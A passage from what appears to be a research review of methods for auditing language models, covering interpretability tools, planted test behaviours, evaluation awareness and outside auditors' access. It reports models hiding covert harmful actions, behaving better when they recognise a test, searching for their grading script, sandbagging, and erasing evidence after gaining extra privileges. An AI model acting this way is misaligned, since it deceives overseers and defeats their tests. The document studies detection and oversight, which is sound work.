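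where $I$ measures, in units called nats, how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If that is 0.02 nats, the tool can add at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. The lower limit is zero because an ideal auditor can ignore a useless tool. When honesty steering cut success from 35.5% to 22.3%, the loss came from an agent that did not ignore it.

The upper limit implies that internal tools add little when a model explains itself honestly. To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted its other decisions.

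| Method | Truthful explanations | No explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Search over simple rules, no tool | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

Prefilling outperformed the other methods when the explanations were true but made results worse when they were false. The gradient tool, which estimates how much each fact affects the decision, helped in every case. Most other internal tools gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they measured the wrong thing. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the gradient tool's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mostly on which fact was being scored.

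The last row comes from a program designed around the fact that the decisions followed a short tree of yes-or-no tests. It tried out such trees and, without access to the model's internals, came within about three points of the best internal tool throughout. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped nearly as much as internal access. Real auditors seldom have that knowledge, and they also face larger models and less tidy rules.

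### Newer tools

A single new tool can change the sign of the gap between white-box and black-box tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Attached to a different model, the adapter makes it describe its own behaviour when asked. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the best black-box tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The gap therefore went from −9 points to +6, although the models under test had not changed. The adapter's lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues put their best black-box tool at 58%.

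The adapter also tends to produce false alarms when a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report. With the adapter, 33% of answers from the two sandbaggers in the UK AI Security Institute's game claimed some form of sandbagging, but so did 16% of answers from AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. AuditBench's scoring hides this problem because the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. On a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective that connected them.

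*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapters' success ranged from nearly perfect to zero across seven behaviours. It proposes training a separate adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data, so the auditor would again need the data as well as the weights.

Natural language autoencoders are improving too, but not in every respect. They consist of one model that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that the descriptions helped Qwen3 8B report things it had picked up but could not readily state, such as a writer's native language. The descriptions did not get better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, even with longer training and a better design.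 On some tasks, longer training made the descriptions less useful even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild an activation, and these may not be the descriptions an auditor needs.

Anthropic already uses the tool to audit models before release. In a case that Bazzani and Mossing recount, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The tool described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The clean-up was visible without the tool. The tool added a possible motive, but a real model has no planted answer to check that motive against.

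### How the test models affect the result

These comparisons also depend on whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but internal tools were still much better at detecting quirks from some methods than from others. Quirks worked into normal post-training were often harder to find than those added afterwards, the usual approach for test models. If natural flaws are more like the quirks worked into post-training, most published results overstate how well internal tools work.

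Damage to the test models can have the opposite effect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) showed that training in a quirk often harms a model's general abilities. Across 19 models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in 163 medical models and had an agent look for them. All three internal tools helped the agent find race bias, but honesty steering made it slightly worse at finding age bias. Prompting worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found with truthful explanations.

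Some test models may have little hidden behaviour to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. An auditor's failure on a weakly trained model is little evidence about the auditor's tools. However, the main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, which Sheshadri and colleagues found to show their planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama.

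A negative gap does not show that a model's secrecy training went deep. Cywiński and colleagues' models kept their secrets when asked directly, but two of the three revealed them almost every time when they wrote the user's turns. The training apparently did little beyond teaching the assistant character to keep quiet. This is shallow in much the same way as refusal training that affects only the first few tokens of a response, and a black-box method was enough to expose it.

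## Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, and it can change how the model behaves. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only in tests can't confirm or rule this out by writing more prompts, because the model may recognise those as tests too. Such behaviour could survive long harmful openings and clever jailbreaks, so it would look deep to anyone limited to prompting.

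Safety training could plausibly produce such behaviour. Developers train models largely in artificial situations, where a model that behaves well only when a situation looks artificial earns the same reward as one that always behaves well. Training therefore does little to discourage the first kind of model, just as it does little to discourage refusals that affect only the first few tokens of a response.

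How far this misleads a test depends on two things. Let $q_T$ be the share of test conversations that the model takes for tests, and $q_D$ the share of ordinary conversations that it takes for tests. Let $m_a$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test and $m_u$ its rate when it does not. The test then understates misbehaviour in ordinary use by

$$(q_T - q_D)(m_u - m_a).$$

Suppose a model recognises half of all tests and never mistakes an ordinary conversation for one. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't, its misbehaviour rate will be 15% in tests and 20% in ordinary use. This calculation assumes that tests and ordinary conversations are otherwise alike, and that recognition doesn't depend on how strongly a situation tempts the model to misbehave. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but an auditor still needs to know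 how often the model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

### Stated and unstated awareness

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) recalls that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, first saw this unprompted in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In a later project with OpenAI, the rate for an experimental model rose from 2% at an early stage of reinforcement learning to 20.6% at a late stage. The later version regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

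An evaluator with grey-box access to the raw reasoning text can count such remarks, but needs access to the model's activations to find recognition that the model never writes down.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe they chose ranked the test prompt as more test-like about 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random directions and 68% for a probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no". The researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts, so the 82% is probably a little high.

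They then applied the probe to four collections of prompts for testing deception. It classed as test-like 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about sandbagging, 81% of those involving role-play, and 37% of those in the fourth collection, which are shorter and more realistic. These results suggest that the model represents the difference between a test and ordinary use, but a probe can't show whether the model acts on that difference.

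Anthropic looked for unstated awareness of being tested in a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit in which an AI investigator puts the model through simulated situations. Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied its tool for translating activations into sentences at the start of each of the model's turns. A grader checked the sentences for signs that the model suspected a test and found none in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%.

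Most of that awareness was unstated. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports unstated awareness in 6.5% of turns and stated awareness in 0.8%, so someone reading only the model's text would have missed nearly nine in ten of the turns that showed awareness. In one scenario, a credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model gently offered crisis line details. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a real person in distress, but its translated activations described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

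These rates depend on whether one counts turns or conversations. About 29% of conversations showed some unstated awareness. A separate probe agreed only weakly with the translation tool, although both clearly flagged some of the same transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate awareness in a later model. It also notes that the graders are mostly from the same family as the model being tested, so they may share its assumptions.

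For comparison, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions. Only seven, or 0.3%, showed unstated awareness, and none showed stated awareness. That is far below the audit's 7.6%, but the stakes in coding sessions are much lower than in scenarios about shutdown or suicide. Anthropic acknowledges that the model might mistake real situations for tests more often when the stakes are high.

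The latest figures are higher, but Anthropic now measures something different. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the activations link the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A transcript can contain many turns, so these percentages are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview. The 43% is also relevant to Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

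OpenAI tracks a related behaviour it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider those results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### Editing o3's reasoning

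An auditor can know that a model recognises tests without knowing whether it would behave worse if it didn't. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in o3 by editing the model's written reasoning and observing what it did next. They counted covert actions, in which the model did something harmful or forbidden and hid it.

When the researchers removed the passages of o3's reasoning in which it suspected a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. They also inserted passages about being in a test, copied from o3's other transcripts, into reasoning that showed no such suspicion, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

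The two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, which is good evidence that their content mattered. If any tampering with the reasoning made o3 behave worse, both edits should have raised the rate. Removing the suspicion brought the rate almost exactly to that of the reasoning that had never contained it. Inserting the suspicion closed only about half of the difference, perhaps because a borrowed passage fits less well in its new context.

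Hobbhahn doesn't know why the effect was only partial. He suggests, among other explanations, that deleting the visible remarks may leave some recognition of the test in the activations. If so, the true effect of test awareness on o3 could be larger than the 11-point rise. But o3 still acted covertly 13.2% of the time when it had written that it might be in a test, which means that much of its misbehaviour did not depend on a belief that it was unobserved.

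With these figures, the formula roughly estimates the error in an ordinary test. If o3 recognised every test and never suspected one in ordinary use, tests would understate its covert actions by 11 points. If it recognised only a fifth of them, the error would be about 2 points.

The experiment required more access than an ordinary customer has, because the researchers had to read o3's raw reasoning, rewrite it and have the model continue from the edited version. They did not need its weights or activations, so this was grey-box work, similar to prefilling the start of an answer.

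### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

A developer may discard the results of a test that the model recognises. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model's responses often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, so the company did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

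Another option is to keep the test and suppress the model's recognition of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes doing this by steering. Anthropic recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, only one of which indicated a test, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get steering vectors. One pair described the assistant as either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" or just having a conversation. Other vectors contrasted fiction with reality, or used a range of system prompts about testing.

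Anthropic then steered the model away from each vector at every layer. The steering strength was about a tenth of the normal activity at the middle layer, roughly the highest it could be before the model's output became strange. As controls, the company used vectors from similar pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. It repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with new vectors for recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring and behaving differently when observed.

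| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors whose suppression clearly raised misbehaviour | One of four | All three |
| Largest increases | Helping users with misuse, obeying harmful system prompts | Helping users with misuse |
| Smaller increases | Self-preservation and power-seeking, unprompted deception | Obeying harmful system prompts, unprompted deception |
| Misbehaviour after suppression, compared with other models left unsteered | Above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
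| Control vectors | Much smaller effects | Small or no clear effects |

Anthropic charts the increases and describes them as modest or moderate. With its test awareness suppressed, Opus 4.6 did worse than its immediate predecessor but better than a model the company had released a few months earlier. In Mythos Preview, the increase in deception came from slightly higher ratings across transcripts, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

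Suppressing test awareness barely changed Opus 4.6's results on several other tests. Its rates of blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime, flattery and misleading users when told to all stayed near zero. Its scores on two sets of practical biology questions also stayed about the same, so Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging there.

Even with steering, the model may have behaved well in the blackmail scenario because it still suspected a test. Steering almost eliminated stated awareness and substantially reduced unstated awareness, but the unstated rate remained fairly high. To measure unstated awareness, Anthropic applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's answer for any of them suggested a test. This method could exaggerate the remaining awareness. If the oracle wrongly reported a test on 2% of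 tokens, independently each time, it would flag about 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness.

For the newest models, there seems to be less published evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour than on how common it is. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best score to that date on Anthropic's behavioural audit. Awareness shaped a choice in 36% of Opus 5.5's audit transcripts, but we can't tell from either figure how much of the good score depends on awareness.

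### Untested conduct or a side effect

The simplest explanation of the Claude results is that suppression shows how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. If so, Opus 4.6 would be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use than its tests suggest.

Anthropic also considers the explanation that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. A real criminal's request might arouse the same suspicion, so steering would remove a safeguard that would have worked in ordinary use. Hobbhahn's account of a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes this plausible. Steering against features for "fake or suspicious content" in that experiment reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and increased misbehaviour. A model that is worse at noticing suspicious content would presumably be easier for a real criminal to fool.

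The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this hypothesis shouldn't be very hard to test. A developer could take real attempts at misuse from its logs and check whether the unsteered model refuses them as often as it refuses similar requests in tests. Equal rates would suggest that the tests were a fair guide to real use. Matching the requests would be difficult, since real ones may be vaguer or less extreme than those in an audit.

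The vectors might also weaken refusal directly. Li and colleagues found that steering vectors for unrelated traits can do this when they overlap with the refusal directions. The pattern in Claude fits this explanation, because the largest increases came where good behaviour usually means refusing a request. Vectors made from sentences about trains are a poor control for this, since there is no reason to expect them to overlap with the refusal directions. They do show that an arbitrary vector of the same strength has little effect, so a general disturbance to the model is an unlikely explanation.

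A better control would first remove the test-awareness vector's component along the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with activations. If misuse still increased, overlap with that direction could not explain the increase. The check would take little extra work because Anthropic already had refusal vectors for Opus 4.6, which it suppressed in the biology tests.

Some evidence suggests that test awareness itself affects behaviour. In Opus 4.6, the three vectors that had little effect on stated awareness also had little effect on misbehaviour. The fourth changed both, as did all three vectors in Mythos Preview. But a vector that reduced suspicion in general would produce the same pattern. The o3 experiment avoids much of this ambiguity, because editing text does not push the activations in an arbitrary direction, and covert actions are not simply failures to refuse. It is the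 strongest evidence here that recognising a test can itself improve a model's behaviour, though it concerns a different model and a different kind of misconduct.

### Good behaviour that depends on the situation

If suppression does reveal how the model behaves when it isn't being tested, some of its safety training is shallow in a way that tests of token depth, spread, durability and removal could all miss. A model might pass those tests only when the situation looks like a test.

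Safety training would be shallower in some models than in others. Removing o3's suspicion that it was being tested nearly doubled its rate of covert actions. But Mythos Preview still behaved better with its awareness suppressed than Opus 4.6 did without any steering, so most of its good behaviour apparently did not depend on whatever the vectors removed. Steering left some awareness in place in Opus 4.6 and may have done so in Mythos Preview too, so the experiment may understate how much good behaviour depended on awareness.

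If suspicion instead helps the model recognise misuse, its refusals are only as reliable as the cues that make it suspicious. It would still refuse an attacker whose requests look contrived, but perhaps not one who makes them look like routine work. If the vectors simply overlap with refusal, the results show how small an internal change can weaken refusal, but provide little evidence about whether the model behaves differently in tests.

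Training models not to mention tests would not solve the problem. Hobbhahn recounts that in the project with OpenAI, the researchers filtered out training examples in which the model mentioned being in a test, but its stated awareness still rose during a short training run. He worries that any remedy could make awareness less visible without making it less common. The blackmail test on Opus 4.6 illustrates this risk. Stated awareness almost disappeared while much of the unstated awareness remained, so an auditor who could read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone.

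## The case for and against giving auditors white-box access

Anthropic could measure unstated awareness of testing in its own models because it holds their weights. Outside auditors can do the same only if a developer gives them white-box access. When Casper and colleagues argued for such access in 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had relied mainly on prompts and answers.

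One argument for white-box access is that auditors with only black-box access have to guess which inputs matter, because one prompt can prove that a model has a fault but no finite set of prompts can prove that it has none. They also see only the whole system, so they can't study the model separately from the filters around it.

### Attacks, interpretation, fine-tuning and documents

Access to a model's internals makes attacks stronger. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, in which the attacker either reuses a string found on an open model or estimates the target's gradients from many queries. An auditor with white-box access can compute those gradients directly. Auditors can also attack the activations. This takes less computation because the gradients pass through fewer layers, and it may expose faults that are hard to trigger with words. Casper and colleagues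 reason that a model that withstands such attacks should withstand prompts too, but most of their evidence comes from image models. For language models, they concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, but argue that white-box attacks find different faults.

Interpreting a model's internals could in principle provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect answers that don't seem to pander. It would be much stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. But a capable model almost certainly represents what a user has just said about themselves, so this test would rarely provide that evidence. Interpretation tools have also had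 mixed results in practice, as in AuditBench.

The argument for fine-tuning has held up better. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to fine-tune models to search for dormant abilities, and the later experiments on unlearned and password-locked models showed that fine-tuning on a few examples can bring such abilities back.

Auditors also need information from outside the model. The developer's code and settings can save them weeks of work setting up a fine-tuning test, and the results of internal tests help them look where the developer did not. They can check whether a fix worked if they have the weights from before and after it. Training data can reveal where a fault came from. For example, researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

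Casper and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny requires deeper access, and that auditors should always state what access they had and what methods they used. This disclosure places little burden on developers, and it would help readers even when the access was limited.

### What Apollo Research proposes

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for specific kinds of access, mainly because models have begun to recognise tests. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that this affects every black-box result. It says they should receive at least the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and activations. Raw reasoning helps evaluators distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake. Versions with reduced safeguards may show tendencies that safety training suppressed but didn't remove,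 and activations may show deceptive aims as well as unstated awareness of being tested.

If a developer steers its model to suppress test awareness, as Anthropic did, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have a steerable endpoint, an interface that lets them do the same. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluations used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

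Under a parity rule, nobody has to keep a list of techniques up to date, and the developer has the burden of proof. But on its own, the rule would reward developers for doing no white-box testing, since they would then not have to give outsiders white-box access. The fixed minimum guards against this. Apollo's claim that training can't hide things as easily in activations as in outputs is less certain, since Jiang and colleagues' probe could not tell the dissociated models from the originals. Apollo also tests models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in the access it recommends.

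By September 2026 Apollo Research was arguing for embedded evaluators, who work with a company's internal systems and staff much as an employee would. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from the company's internal use of the model. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried to do so in internal use, and the developer would detect reasoning about subversion. Access to the weights helps mainly with the claim about tendencies. An auditor needs training records and logs to check what training rewarded or what the model did inside the company.

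### How the need depends on the threat

The same intervention can be a rehearsal of a real attack or something no attacker could do, depending on who might cause the harm.

| Source of harm | What it can change | What an intervention tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with published or stolen weights | Everything | How well a realistic attack works |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | The weights, through training examples | Fine-tuning is a realistic attack, but steering is not |
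| A customer who can only send prompts | The input | How much margin the safeguards have, or which prompts to look for |
| The model itself | Its own behaviour in tests | Whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test |

Theft can move a closed model into the top row. Let $q$ be the chance that the weights leak while the model is still dangerous. With $b$ and $w$ again the highest compliance rates reached by prompting and by intervention, a rough estimate of the overall success rate is

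$$(1-q)\,b + q\,w.$$

If $b$ is 0.05, $w$ is 0.85 and $q$ is 0.1, the result is $0.045 + 0.085 = 0.13$, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the one-in-ten chance of a leak. This calculation ignores how many people would attack in each case and how much the developer's monitoring would catch. Still, a developer who wants to dismiss the results of interventions has to argue that $q$ is low.

Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable when users can modify the model, either because its weights are public or because the developer sells fine-tuning. An auditor of a fine-tuning service should test both the model and the filters that screen training examples, since an attacker has to get past both.

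Auditors learn more from a failed intervention than from a successful one about what customers can do with prompts alone. A model that keeps refusing under strong fine-tuning will probably resist most prompts too, though not always attacks spread over several messages. A successful intervention suggests that a prompt might have the same effect. The auditor can use gradients to search for one and report it to the developer. If a serious search finds none, the weakness is still a reason for caution, but the auditor has not shown that customers can exploit it.

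### Access, data and compute varied together

Arguments about access usually assume that the auditor's other resources stay the same. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together. Access ranged from the model's output alone, to its token probabilities or raw score, to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data as the number of queries or transcripts, and compute as the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit.

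For every combination of access $\ell$, data $n$ and compute $p$, they trained probes and recorded the best audit quality, $P(\ell, n, p)$. A level curve joins all the combinations that give the same quality,

$$\{(\ell, n, p) : P(\ell, n, p) = c\}.$$

Suppose 100 queries with access to the output alone give the same quality as 50 queries with access to every hidden layer. Both combinations lie on the same curve, so access to the hidden layers can replace 50 queries. If a curve runs parallel to the data axis, more queries make no difference. Another kind of probe might do better with the same resources, so each $P$ is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

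Goyal and colleagues applied this to three audits. In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers the researchers had trained. In the manipulation audit, with 1,500 classifiers, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input so that the model's decision was reversed but its confidence stayed about the same.

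The third audit looked for lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise got right. The probe ran on the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

The score for manipulation and lying is AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

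| Audit | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (average error) | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is large enough | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation (AUROC) | Rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect |
| Lying (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less for each further one | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

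An auditor can measure fairness well with black-box access, because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. More queries make those averages more precise, and the hidden layers add little information beyond the outputs.

The probe needed white-box access to detect manipulation. With only the classifier's decisions, it stayed at about 0.50, and more data or compute did not help. Activations from the layer nearest the input helped as much as those from the layer nearest the output, probably because they kept traces of the input the model had processed. However, the dishonest developer in this simulation passed on genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue plausibly that faking several layers consistently is harder than changing an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake them.

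More data could partly replace white-box access when probes were used to detect lies. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. The tradeoff between data and access also varied between models. A probe given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, where more data could also make up for the missing layers. A rule that sets the required access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

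Real auditors do not know in advance how a model will lie, so Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on three new kinds of lie. The model denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, picked a different answer under the same kind of pressure than it did in neutral conditions, or claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. Probes that used all the layers and all the data scored an average of 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie but 0.67 on the new ones.

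On lies about a choice of answer, scores peaked when the probe had only token probabilities and fell slightly as it gained hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, they ended near chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More data also tended to make probes with hidden layers worse on new lies. The probes had probably learned signs that a model had been told to lie, which don't help when it lies for another reason, and deeper access gives a probe more of these signs to learn.

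Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can replace another, because some faults, such as backdoors, are very hard to find through queries even for an auditor with the full training data. The manipulation audit supports this view, unlike the fairness audit. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. Under such rules, a developer that refuses to share activations could offer more queries instead for a fairness audit, but not for a check on whether the model's answers are genuine.

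This experiment provides little evidence about the strongest techniques. The auditor could read activations but not change them, had no access to gradients or weights, and could not fine-tune the model, so all three audits were static tests. The diminishing returns apply to reading more layers, and steering or fine-tuning might show a different pattern.

### Theft, secrets, misuse and cost

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so developers have good reason to fear losing the weights. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does not completely remove the risk. Token probabilities can reveal the width of a model's layers, and Charnock and colleagues cite attacks that used richer access to recover some of a model's parameters. Casper and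 colleagues observe that a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, but that products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have the dispute settled.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank the threats to remote audits by the attacker's resources and by how much the attack depends on intent. The threats range from someone accidentally posting an access key in public to a state using unknown software flaws to steal the weights. Expiring accounts, narrow permissions and activity logs protect reasonably well against careless mistakes but much less well against a state. But a state can also attack the developer directly, so the relevant risk is the additional risk from the audit.

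Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Non-disclosure agreements can limit this, and Casper and colleagues argue that employees may leak more than auditors would, because developers already recruit researchers from one another. They concede that, without outside legal structures, developers might find it harder to enforce protective rules on auditors than on their own staff.

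An evaluator could misuse a model that doesn't refuse requests, for instance to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked record of successful bypasses would help others do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend background checks, supervised access and strict rules for handling documents, all of which other industries use. Deeper audits also take up staff time and may delay a release, though common standards and a single point of contact would reduce both problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak support for white-box audits, because companies have mostly volunteered shallow access.

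### Expertise, false assurance and independence

Few people can do this work well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the research centre GovAI, calls for more evaluators without lowering standards of skill or independence. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their results suggest dividing the work, with the outside auditors taking on audits that depend mainly on outputs.

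A poor audit can be worse than none if it makes people trust a model without good reason. Casper and colleagues use this as an argument against black-box audits, but it applies to white-box ones too. A clean result from a lie detector that reads every layer would sound authoritative, even though such detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Auditors can reduce the risk by publishing how often their method fails and what access they had.

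Evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill for access have a reason not to offend the developer. A reader commenting on *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* discusses the worry that staff at evaluation organisations fear losing access if they speak out. The reader considers this a better criticism than the movement of staff between regulators and industry, which the reader attributes to scarce expertise. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose their access, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

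Those conditions would not prevent a developer from narrowing an inquiry. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. GovAI proposes settling access and independence in advance and giving evaluators parity with the developer's staff who do similar work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) points out that even then, the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

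### Arrangements short of handing over the weights

Developers can offer several kinds of access between a chat window and a copy of the model.

| Arrangement | What an auditor can measure | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | How much training undoes refusals, and whether hidden skills return | Finding where in the model the change happens |
| Steerable endpoint | How behaviour changes when a chosen vector is added | Reading activations, or testing vectors the interface does not allow |
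| Secure room at the developer | Almost anything, including new tests suggested by early results | Travel, time and independence from the host |
| Secure hardware | Benchmark scores, in an early trial | Most interventions on large models |
| Tests run by the developer to the auditor's specification | Anything the auditor can write down in advance | Following up surprises, and checking that the developer ran the test faithfully |

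The details of an interface determine what auditors can test. A fine-tuning service that filters out harmful examples blocks the test an auditor needs, so Charnock and colleagues specify unfiltered fine-tuning. If a steerable endpoint offers only the developer's vectors, an auditor can repeat the experiment on Claude's test awareness but can't find out whether those vectors also weaken refusal. To do that, the auditor would need to supply other vectors, including random ones of the same size.

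Tests run by the developer can still be sophisticated. Casper and colleagues describe one proposal in which auditors develop their code with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit it to run on the real system. This works better for a fixed measurement than for an open-ended investigation.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site audits because these give the most control over sensitive material, but expect some governments to resist foreign inspectors. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections and, according to Casper and colleagues, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

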